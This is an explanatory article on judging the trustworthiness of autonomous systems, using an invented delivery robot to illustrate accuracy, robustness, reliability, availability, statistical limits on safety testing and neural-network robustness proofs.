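# Judging whether an autonomous system can be trusted: accuracy in changing conditions, and the analysis of failure and downtime

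## What accuracy, robustness, failure and downtime mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides and acts with little or no human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, robot vacuum cleaners and some software agents. Engineers usually distinguish these from automated machines, which follow a largely fixed course towards a goal their makers set. An autonomous system responds to what its sensors detect, and often to what it has learned, so its makers cannot list in advance everything it will do. The boundary between the two is loose. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 review of 128 works by Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, found authors applying the term to anything from simple automated controllers to complex learning agents.

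Nobody supervises each action of an autonomous system, so the people who use it or share a street with it need grounds for trusting it before it starts work. One ground is how often its decisions are right as conditions change. Another is what its makers know in advance about how it fails, how long it then stays out of service, and what happens in the meantime. Engineers give the words "accurate", "reliable", "available" and "safe" narrower meanings than they have in ordinary use, and a system can be one of these without being the others.

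### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) distinguishes trust, which is a person's state of mind, from trustworthiness, the property of a system that would justify that trust. People may refuse to use a sound machine because they cannot judge it. Others trust too much, like the Tesla drivers Devitt mentions, who ignored the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel because they believed the car did not need them. People also rely on things they do not trust, such as online services with privacy policies they dislike.

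In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper that sets out a common vocabulary for computer engineers, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". People may accept the dependence without thinking about it, or even unwillingly. By this definition, we can tell whether people trust a system from how they depend on it, without asking how they feel. For example, a shop owner who keeps no human courier in reserve trusts the delivery robot, even if the owner denies it.

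For Devitt, trustworthiness depends mainly on reliability and accuracy. An autonomous system is trustworthy if people can rely on it being right. Her example is a ship's compass, which a sailor can trust if it adjusts to the rise and fall of the waves and keeps pointing to magnetic north. If the sailor lands on the wrong shore, she may wonder whether somebody has used iron nails that pull the needle away. She needs the compass to be both reliable and accurate. A compass that always points ten degrees east of north is consistent but never right. If it points north on most days and wanders on the rest, it is often right, but it is little use to a sailor who cannot tell which days it is wrong.

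Devitt also includes adaptability and redundancy under reliability. A rescue dog may have to dig through an avalanche even if it has never encountered one, and she calls this adaptability a higher-order reliability because the handlers rely on the dog to adapt. Redundancy means having spare parts that can take over, which makes a system more reliable and hence more trustworthy. For example, a Boeing 747 has more engines than it needs to stay in the air, and the Space Shuttle ran four identical computers as a redundant set.

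Adaptability does not fit well within reliability, because engineers define reliability for stated conditions, and nobody can state the conditions of an avalanche that the dog has yet to meet. Even a thousand successful searches in woodland are weak evidence that the dog can search in snow. It is clearer to use a separate word, robustness, for how well accuracy holds when conditions differ from those the makers built and tested for. Redundancy is also limited, because spare parts help only if they do not all fail together. Identical copies protect against worn or damaged hardware, as Avižienis and colleagues note, but not against a design fault that every copy shares. When one cause disables several parts, or a whole fleet, at once, this is usually called a common-cause failure.

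Devitt thinks trust involves more than reliability. Philosophers doubt that anyone trusts a shelf, even one that holds books reliably, because a shelf cannot apologise for failing. She takes from management research a model of trust with two components, competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). She suggests that integrity may matter more in the engineers and companies behind a machine than in the machine itself. A reviewer objected that reliability is a sign of competence, not a component of it. Devitt replied that a skilled carpenter with years of experience can still become unreliable when he has serious problems in his life, so reliability must be distinct from skill and experience. Her example works for a carpenter, but it is less clear how anyone would measure a machine's skill except by counting how often it does the job correctly.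 Máté and colleagues also complain that most of the model's parts are hard to quantify.

How reliable a system must be depends on its job. Devitt imagines a robot that picks capsicums and is allowed to drop one in ten, and then the same software in a rescue robot lifting children out of a boat. The acceptable error rate for the rescue robot is almost zero.

### Longer lists of qualities

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) use a longer list in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*. They collected terms from more than 60 papers and standards and grouped those with similar meanings into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, "regulatability" (how easily a regulator can check and understand the system) and ethical behaviour. They cite Devitt as holding that all other properties stem from reliability and accuracy. That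 goes further than she did, since she also leaves a place for integrity.

Chance and colleagues treat accuracy as a possible measure of functionality, not as one of their eight headings. They mention availability under both security and usability, so a buyer who wants to know how long a robot will be out of action has no single heading to look under. Their method also has a weakness, because sorting the words that authors use shows what those authors like to discuss, which may not be what keeps a system working.

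The lists of required properties have kept growing. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a research workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) argue that safety, security and dependability are still essential but no longer enough. They add privacy, sustainability, transparency and respect for social norms, among others. They also list trustworthiness as a single item covering respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, whereas Chance and colleagues use the word for the whole list.

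Máté and colleagues found no widely accepted scheme that links the qualities of a trustworthy autonomous system to ways of measuring them, and they propose one with two pillars, ability and assessability. Ability is the system's capacity to dependably do what its makers intend, and it includes validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience. Assessability is how well people can check that ability and justify their confidence in it, through transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. Most of the qualities under ability have familiar measures, such as the average time between failures for reliability and the recovery time for resilience, but measures for assessability are less settled.

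They try the scheme on a robot vacuum cleaner. Validity becomes the share of the floor that the machine covers, with illustrative grades at 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%. Reliability includes how often it gets stuck, and resilience includes how often it frees itself. Users and certification agencies end up with different lists, because users largely take a vacuum cleaner's safety for granted and an agency cannot. Under the scheme, privacy and fairness are constraints on what the makers should intend in the first place, not extra pillars, and a given use may or may not call for them.

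Máté and colleagues say that their proposed scheme still needs empirical validation and that their sorting of earlier work under the two pillars is a matter of interpretation. The division is still useful because accuracy and downtime both belong to ability, and a robot could do well on both without keeping records that would let an outsider confirm it.

### From fault to failure

People use "failure" for a broken part, a wrong reading inside the machine and the accident that follows. Avižienis and colleagues give each its own name. A fault is the cause, such as a design defect, a damaged component or a disturbance from outside. An error is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong as a result. A failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service.

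Suppose a pavement delivery robot must decide at every kerb whether it can cross, and its vision software handles reflections badly. This weakness is a fault, which lies dormant on dry days. On a wet night, headlights glare off the road and activate the fault, and the robot's internal picture of the street shows an empty lane where there is a car. This wrong picture is an error. The next camera image may overwrite it before the robot acts on it, or a radar reading may contradict it. A failure occurs only if neither happens and the robot rolls off the kerb in front of the car.

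The same chain applies at every level. A failure of the camera unit is a fault in the robot. If the robot fails by stopping across a cycle path, that failure is an external fault for anyone who depends on the path.

Avižienis and colleagues describe a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and that qualification matters for machines that learn. A trained network may misread a wet road even though no component has broken and no line of code is wrong. Perhaps the training data included too few wet nights, but someone has to decide what counts as the fault. People can also disagree about whether a system has failed. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by its written specification, because the specification may be defective. A robot that follows all its rules for cars but has no rule for bicycles fails when it hits a cyclist, and its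 makers may not learn of the gap until then.

Failures also differ in kind. Some systems halt, while others keep running erratically. Some failures trigger a warning and some do not, and the warning mechanism can itself fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. If a delivery robot halts and reports it, the shop loses a delivery. Far more harm can follow if the robot misperceives the street and keeps moving without alerting anyone. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe only if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is similar in size to the benefit of normal service. Designers often aim for this with a fallback state that the system enters when it cannot go on, such as stopping at the kerb, though stopping in the middle of the road would not be a minor failure.

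### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy is the share of decisions or tasks that a system gets right under stated conditions. The last three words carry much of the meaning, as some invented figures for the delivery robot show. On dry days it judges 99% of crossings correctly, in rain 95%, and on wet nights 80%. Its overall accuracy depends on how often each condition occurs in real use, which engineers call the operational profile. Suppose that over the year 70% of crossings fall on dry days, 20% in rain and 10% on wet nights. Then

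accuracy = 0.70 × 99% + 0.20 × 95% + 0.10 × 80% = 96.3%.

In winter the mix shifts to 40%, 30% and 30%, and the same sum gives 92.1%.

| Conditions (all figures invented) | Accuracy | Share of crossings, whole year | Wrong per 1,000 crossings, whole year | Share of crossings, winter | Wrong per 1,000 crossings, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 99% | 70% | 7 | 40% | 4 |
| Rain | 95% | 20% | 10 | 30% | 15 |
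| Wet night | 80% | 10% | 20 | 30% | 60 |
| All crossings | 96.3% (year), 92.1% (winter) | 100% | 37 | 100% | 79 |

The robot has the same parts and software in both columns of errors, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes per thousand crossings in one as in the other. Even over the whole year, wet nights account for a tenth of the crossings and more than half of the errors. A maker who reported 96.3% accuracy would be telling the truth, but a town that bought the robots in November could reasonably feel misled.

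Robustness concerns the drop in accuracy from 99% to 80%, which neither average shows. A rival robot that scored 96% in all three conditions would be slightly less accurate over the year (96.0% against 96.3%) but clearly more accurate in winter (96.0% against 92.1%). The better choice depends on the weather the buyer expects and how sure the buyer is of that forecast.

Definitions of robustness also vary. Avižienis and colleagues define it as dependability in the face of external faults. Farrell and colleagues also include faults in the system's own hardware and software, and allow a robust system to provide reduced service while the problem lasts. By this second definition, a delivery robot that slowed sharply in the rain but still judged its crossings well would count as robust, even though its parcels arrived late.

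Accuracy is also limited because it gives every mistake the same weight. A robot that waits at an empty road makes an error, as does one that drives out in front of a van. Two robots with 96.3% accuracy could make these two kinds of error in quite different proportions, and the percentage would not show the difference.

### Reliability, availability and downtime

Reliability is the probability that a system works correctly for a given time, or a given number of tasks, under stated conditions. The usual summary of reliability for a repairable machine is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next.

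The US Department of the Army's *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems* (2007), a manual for managers of military facilities, explains how to use mean time between failures (MTBF) to calculate the probability of running for t hours without a failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate, that probability is e^(−t/MTBF). With an invented MTBF of 50 hours, the delivery robot would have about an 85% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift and a 37% chance of lasting the full 50 hours. According to the manual, a constant rate is a fair description of most systems because they contain many parts of different ages. The assumption is less sound for a robot whose failures cluster on wet nights.

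An MTBF also depends on what counts as a failure. The 50 hours cover only breakdowns that put the robot out of service. If the robot makes four crossings an hour, then at 37 wrong judgements per thousand it misjudges a crossing about once every seven hours. Counting those misjudgements as failures too lowers the MTBF from 50 hours to about six.

Downtime is time in which a system should be working but cannot, and reliability gives no information about how long it lasts. Adams (2016), in *Availability*, a short NASA note, makes this point: the quantity that deals with downtime is availability, the share of the time the system should be working in which it is able to work. The basic formula needs one more figure, the mean time to repair (MTTR), which is the average time from a failure until the system works again:

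availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

With 50 hours between failures and 2 hours per repair, the robot's availability is 50/52, or 96.2%. If each repair took half an hour, availability would rise to 99.0%, even though the robot would break down just as often.

Availability depends only on the ratio of the two times, so very different machines can have the same availability. A robot that ran for 5 hours and then stopped for 12 minutes would also be available 96.2% of the time, and so would one that ran for 500 hours and then stopped for 20 hours. The shop might hardly notice a 12-minute stop, while a 20-hour stop would lose it a couple of days' deliveries. But the robot with the longer stops would be stranded in the street far less often.

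The formula can also overstate availability, because it is easy to leave out waiting time. Adams distinguishes inherent availability, which counts only repairs as downtime, from achieved availability, which adds scheduled maintenance, and operational availability, which also adds delays over parts, transport and paperwork. If the delivery robot waits 6 hours for a van before a 2-hour repair begins, its availability is 50/58, or 86.2%, leaving aside scheduled maintenance. Cutting the repair to half an hour raises this only to 88.5%, so a second van would help this operator more than a faster mechanic.

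The measuring period also matters. The Department of the Army manual gives the example of a system that must be available 95% of the time, with total downtime capped at ten hours. This requirement permits the full ten hours of downtime over 240 hours, 1.2 hours over 24 hours, and three minutes over a single hour, so almost any breakdown during a one-hour test means failing it. Ten hours of downtime gives an availability of 95.8% over 240 hours but 99.9% over 7,200 hours.

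### Safety, and where the qualities part company

Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service and count any period of incorrect service as an outage. An operator's screen can show a robot as available because it is running, even while it misjudges every fifth crossing. Calculating availability from the hours in which the motors had power therefore overstates it.

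Safety is a separate property, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can be safe in this sense without doing anything useful. Chance and colleagues observe that a stationary vehicle does no harm but also makes no progress. They imagine a driverless car in a crowded market square, where a human driver in Britain would edge forward until people made way. A car that kept as far as possible from every pedestrian would not move until the market closed.

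High reliability does not guarantee safety. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, told MIT News that engineers learn to treat the two as the same thing, and that this is a mistake in complex systems. She said more and more accidents arise from interactions among components that all meet their requirements. For example, the delivery robot's brakes and a level crossing's warning light might both work as specified, but the robot might still stop on the rails because nobody had considered the two together.

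Makers can often improve one quality by giving up some of another. Suppose the delivery robot's makers withdraw it on wet nights, narrowing what engineers call its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they offer it. Its accuracy over the year rises from 96.3% to 98.1%, and in winter from 92.1% to 97.3%, with no change to the software. But it no longer attempts three in ten winter crossings. A shop that had promised evening deliveries would count those wet nights as downtime. The makers could answer that the robot was never meant to work on wet nights, and would still calculate its availability as 96.2%.

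## Theory: how much testing can prove

The previous section used invented error rates for the delivery robot and treated them as exact. A real maker has to estimate these rates from trials. The estimates are weakest for the mistakes that matter most, because those should be so rare that the trials may end before one happens. Statistical theory gives the number of trials needed to support a claim, and for some claims that is far more than anyone could run.

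### The failure-free bound

Many of the robot's 37 wrong judgements per thousand crossings only delay it, as when it waits at an empty road. Suppose its makers want to show that the dangerous kind, rolling out in front of a vehicle, happens less than once in 10,000 crossings. They send the robot out with an attendant and need to know how many crossings it must complete without a dangerous mistake to support that claim.

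Let p be the probability of a dangerous mistake at any one crossing, and assume that it is the same at every crossing and that crossings do not affect one another. The probability of n crossings without a dangerous mistake is then (1 − p)^n. A robot with p equal to one in 10,000 would get through 1,000 crossings cleanly about 90% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. The makers want a run so long that a robot this bad would complete it only 5% of the time:

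(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a p of one in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 flawless crossings. At four crossings an hour and eight hours a day, one robot would need two and a half years to complete them, and a fleet of twenty would need about seven weeks.

Engineers would say that the clean run supports the claim "with 95% confidence", meaning that a robot that missed the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is different from saying that the robot has a 95% chance of meeting the target. Asking for 99% confidence raises the 3 to 4.6, or 46,000 crossings. At 95% confidence, one dangerous mistake during the trial raises the 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

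The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the trial. If the 30,000 crossings follow the yearly profile, 3,000 of them fall on wet nights, and a clean run of 3,000 supports only a bound of one in 1,000 for those nights. In the worst case that fits this evidence, all the dangerous mistakes happen on wet nights, at nearly that rate. The robot would then meet its target over the year but make up to three dangerous mistakes per 10,000 crossings in winter, when wet nights are three times as common.

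### Hundreds of millions of miles

Human drivers kill people so rarely per mile that showing driverless cars are no deadlier would take a very long test. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, starts from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

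That is the best case. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only put a ceiling on it, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count: (1.96/0.20)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even longer, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries and crashes are easier to study because they are more common. Reported injuries came to about 77 per 100 million miles, so by the 3/p rule, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

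Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that autonomous cars were safe before they went on sale. Commercial fleets have since covered distances on the scale of their first figure, 275 million miles, but only after release and over many versions of the software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the calculation dated and lists what it leaves out. Every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles driven before it. The human rate varies a good deal with the kind of road and driver, and a company can choose to compare its cars with a rate that makes them look safer. A good average can also hide an increased risk to some group of people. None of these objections reduces the number of miles required, and most are reasons to trust the total less even after a fleet has driven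 it.

### What the 1993 papers had already shown

On the same mailing list, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither of two 1993 papers that had described the same problem in aviation, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies, they could still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

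Fixing bugs makes a program more reliable, but reaching the reliability that aircraft need can still take too much testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program whose probability of failing on a given input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the level aircraft need, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program at normal speed.

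The improvement slows because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and later fixes remove bugs that would seldom have caused trouble. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the testing of a military-style command and control program. Between the program's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

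They also asked what somebody with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing such ignorance, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers must already have observed a billion such hours.

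Running several versions of the program side by side, each written by a different team, helps less than it might seem because the versions do not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail too. The probability that all the versions fail together therefore cannot be calculated by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Measuring how strongly the failures are correlated requires the same impossible amount of testing as before.

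Readers sometimes took the 1993 argument to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said they had meant no such number, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment was sound and whether the program that marked the answers was correct. They still believed their main message, that for some systems no one could demonstrate before use that the requirements were met.

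### Starting from a belief

If testing cannot provide enough confidence, the rest has to come from other evidence, such as the design, the developers' record or earlier simulations. Bayesian statistics is the usual way to combine this evidence with test results. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Together these probabilities are called the prior, and the test results then raise or lower them.

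The weak point is the prior, because nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. People tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when a test has produced no failures, the answer depends heavily on that choice. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids picking a curve by using conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence justifies and the method finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with those statements.

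In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the developers met their engineering goal of making the car a hundred times safer than a human driver, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor is also certain that the rate cannot be below one death in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines can fail whatever the software does. Infinitely many priors are consistent with these two beliefs. The assessor tests a much weaker claim than the developers' goal, namely that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

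Zhao and colleagues prove that the prior giving this claim the least support after n miles without a death has only two points. It places the 90% exactly at the engineering goal, the highest rate that still meets it, and the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where the car barely fails the claim. An unsafe car at that rate is the hardest to detect, because it kills so rarely that a long run without a death is quite likely.

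The last step is easiest to calculate in odds. Before the test, the odds in favour of the safe car are 9 to 1. Each clean mile is slightly more likely for the safe car than for the unsafe one, so n clean miles multiply the odds by about e^((h − g)n), where g is the goal and h is the human rate. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean run has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the run has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

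The same formula applies to the delivery robot. Suppose its makers aimed for a rate of one dangerous mistake in 100,000 crossings and want to claim a rate below one in 10,000.

| Confidence in the engineering goal before testing | Factor by which the odds must grow | Car: miles without a death | Robot: crossings without a dangerous mistake (invented case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million | 8,300 |
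| 50% | 19 | 273 million | 32,700 |
| 10% | 171 | 476 million | 57,100 |
| None stated (3/p rule) | – | 275 million | 30,000 |

Most of the saving in the first row comes from the prior. Anyone who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as one. The 69 million miles only raise that confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no miles at all. The argument therefore depends on what justifies the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine-learned parts, that only has to bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a small conventional program with established methods, and can look at how often similar programs that passed similar checks later proved sound. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such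 track records are long enough. If a development method has produced ten good systems out of ten, and there is no other information, the chance that the eleventh will be good is 11/12, or about 92%.

The method is also stricter than using an ordinary prior. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. Once a death has occurred, the most pessimistic prior places its 90% on an almost perfect car instead of on the goal. A death would be close to impossible for such a car, so it is strong evidence against that possibility. By the same formula, one death would raise the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. In a longer example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor would need 79 billion miles to claim a rate 20% below the human one, compared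 with 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's method.

Such extreme numbers are due as much to the target as to the method. A farm or factory vehicle that has to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 miles, with a goal of one in 10,000 and the same 90% confidence, would need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

### A new city or a new version

Both calculations so far assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. But companies update the software and move into new cities, and they want to keep counting the miles already driven. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by having the assessor also state how confident he or she is that the car will be no worse after the change.

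Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, just enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the claim carries over and the car needs no new miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death in the second city. If the assessor is 80% certain, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the distance driven in the first.

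The most pessimistic prior again explains this result, which seems perverse because 80% confidence ought to be better than none. The prior now has three cases. In the first, the car meets its goal in both cities. In the second, it narrowly misses the goal in both, and the 69 million clean miles are evidence against this. In the third, it is almost perfect in the first city but narrowly misses the goal in the second. Clean miles in the first city are no evidence against this case, because they are what one would expect from an almost perfect car. An assessor who is 80% sure puts the other 20% on this third case, and only miles in the second city can reduce it.

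More driving in the first city can even weaken the case for trusting the car in the second. After a very long clean run, the best explanation of the record is that the car is almost perfect, and this also gives more weight to the possibility that the second city is different. An assessor could drop the old miles and start again, but would then need independent grounds for being 90% sure that the car meets its goal in the second city. The 69-million-mile figure depended on being 90% sure of this in the first city.

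The same calculation applies when the robot's makers update its vision software. If they had 8,300 clean crossings with the old version and were 99% sure that the new one was no worse, they would need about 2,400 more. If they were only 80% sure, they would need about 22,000. A company that updates its robots every week could hardly finish 22,000 crossings before the next version arrived. It would do better to focus on showing that an update changed nothing important.

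Zhao and colleagues also warn against using a pessimistic prior chosen for one question to answer another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, so using it to estimate the expected rate makes the car look safer than the evidence supports. They consider the falling rate at which human drivers take over from test cars useful only for planning, not as a basis for safety claims.

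### Miles or scenarios

Most driving is uneventful, so developers prefer to test the situations they expect to be difficult. In this approach, called scenario-based testing, they might run a thousand variations of a child stepping out between parked cars rather than wait for it to happen on the road. It is unclear how well a pass rate on hand-picked cases predicts performance in ordinary driving.

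Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a common measure, the probability of failure per scenario. This is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use, with every detail specified, such as speed, position and weather. If testers sort scenarios into groups, they can calculate it by multiplying each group's failure rate by how often the group occurs and adding the results. For the delivery robot's wrong judgements, it is the yearly figure of 37 per thousand, or 3.7%.

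A test report that gives only the failure rates for dry days, rain and wet nights leaves out half of the calculation, which is how often the robot will meet each condition. A report that the robot has "covered" every type of weather leaves out nearly all of it, because coverage records which situations were tried, not how often the robot will fail on the street. Testers who choose the hardest cases within a group also have to correct for that choice before they can use the group's failure rate.

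Testing can also find faults to fix. Zhao and colleagues show that whether scenarios are better for this, as many engineers assume, depends on where the fault lies. Their model has a single fault, which testers remove completely once a test exposes it. If the fault causes a failure in a fraction q of real situations, then t randomly drawn tests miss it with probability (1 − q)^t. If testers divide the t tests equally between n groups, and the fault affects a fraction d of the cases in just one group, the tests miss it with probability (1 − d)^(t/n).

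Take 1,000 tests of the delivery robot and its three kinds of weather. Suppose a fault affects 2% of crossings on wet nights, which make up a tenth of the year, so q is 0.2%. Random testing would miss it 13.5% of the time. Equal testing in the three conditions puts 333 tests on wet nights and would miss it about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the fault affects 0.2% of crossings on dry days, which make up 70% of the year. Random testing would miss it 25% of the time, and equal testing 51%, because two-thirds of the equal tests take place in weather where the fault never appears. (All these figures are invented.)

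Testing all conditions equally is more likely to find a fault than testing in proportion to real use if the faulty condition is rarer in real use than in the equal tests, and less likely if it is more common. Testers do not know in advance which case applies. A test plan can also find many faults that hardly matter. In old data on large IBM systems, a large share of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put that share at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60%. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent fewer failures than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

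The model is deliberately simple, with one fault and perfect repairs, but it is enough to show that neither method is always better. It does not show how a developer should divide a budget, or whether simulated scenarios fail as often as real ones.

### What the log leaves out

All of these calculations need a record of what happened, but real logs often lack detail. A log may show that a safety monitor made a mistake but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, asked how much this matters for a monitor that can overrule a car's planned move. Such a monitor can raise a false alarm, stopping the car for no reason, or miss a danger.

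As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, an assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the log distinguishes the types of mistake. After the first mistake, an assessor whose log does not distinguish the types can recover the lost confidence with a large but finite number of further correct decisions. But an assessor who knows the type, and can set a lower bound only on the total mistake rate, may never recover it.

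The reason is another pessimistic prior. This assessor's evidence doesn't rule out the belief that a good monitor may raise false alarms but never misses a danger. Under that belief, a single missed danger shows that the monitor is not a good one, and no number of later successes can change this. If the log had recorded only "one mistake", the problem would have stayed hidden. If the assessor can justify a tiny minimum rate for each type of mistake, confidence can be regained, but slowly. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, this takes about ten trillion more clean decisions, a thousand times as many as in the analysis that ignores types.

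The infinite penalty for one mistake reflects the harshness of worst-case reasoning more than the behavior of real monitors. In practice, testers should record the type of every failure. Where types are unknown, they should calculate the result for every possible combination of types and use the lowest. The delivery robot's operator, for example, should log whether each misjudgment made the robot wait at an empty road or drive out in front of a van.

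Salako and Muhammad also tested the 3/p rule's assumption that one trial does not affect the next. They allowed for some doubt about it and calculated the lowest confidence the evidence could support. As clean decisions accumulated, this confidence rose at first and then fell, eventually towards zero. A very long clean run can mean that the monitor is good or that easy conditions have lasted a long time. If the robot did its 30,000 crossings in one dry summer, the second explanation would be hard to dismiss.

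### Proofs instead of trials

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, but proofs about neural networks, the learned programs that interpret camera images, usually concern robustness to small changes in an image. Such a proof takes one image and its correct label and shows that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer.

One approach, neural network verification, works through the network's arithmetic. A typical network has layers of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. The verifier lets every pixel vary within a small range and calculates the range of each unit's result. If a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The proof is complete if the network's final score for "car" stays above its score for "empty lane"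 whatever values the units take within their ranges.

The ranges become too wide from layer to layer because the method treats related quantities as if they varied independently. The verifier may then fail to prove something that is true. It can tighten the result by splitting the problem wherever a unit might be either positive or zero, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so thirty units can produce up to about a billion. By 2025 the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, included image networks with millions of parameters and some small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but typical tasks still concerned a small range of inputs around a given example. Proving that a robot interprets every street correctly would first require a formal definition of every street, which nobody has.

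Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks because it never looks inside them. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins clearly, a slight change to the original image cannot overturn the vote, because the noisy copies of the two images are almost the same collection. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the exact limit in 2019. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer at most p_B, the vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than

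R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When only p_A is known, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Suppose the delivery robot's camera image has pixel values between 0 and 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "car". By the 3/n bound, p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. Because p_A is estimated from a sample, even this guarantee holds only with 95% confidence.

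This radius is generous for tampering with a few pixels but tiny for changes in the weather. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale changes the image by about 1.52, which is outside the guarantee, though no person would notice it. A light fog that shifted every value by 6% of the full range would change the image by about 23, seventeen times the radius. Covering that with the same vote would require a σ of about 8.5, and noise that strong would leave nothing of the picture. The network might well recognise the car through the fog anyway, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

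Researchers can instead describe fog by a formula with one adjustable density and prove that the network's answer stays the same at every density up to some limit. The proof covers only the fog in the formula, while real fog also scatters headlights, leaves droplets on the lens and hides distant cars completely. As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. A robustness proof also shows only that the answer will not change, not that it was right. If the network mistakes a dark van for an empty lane, smoothing can certify that wrong answer as robust.

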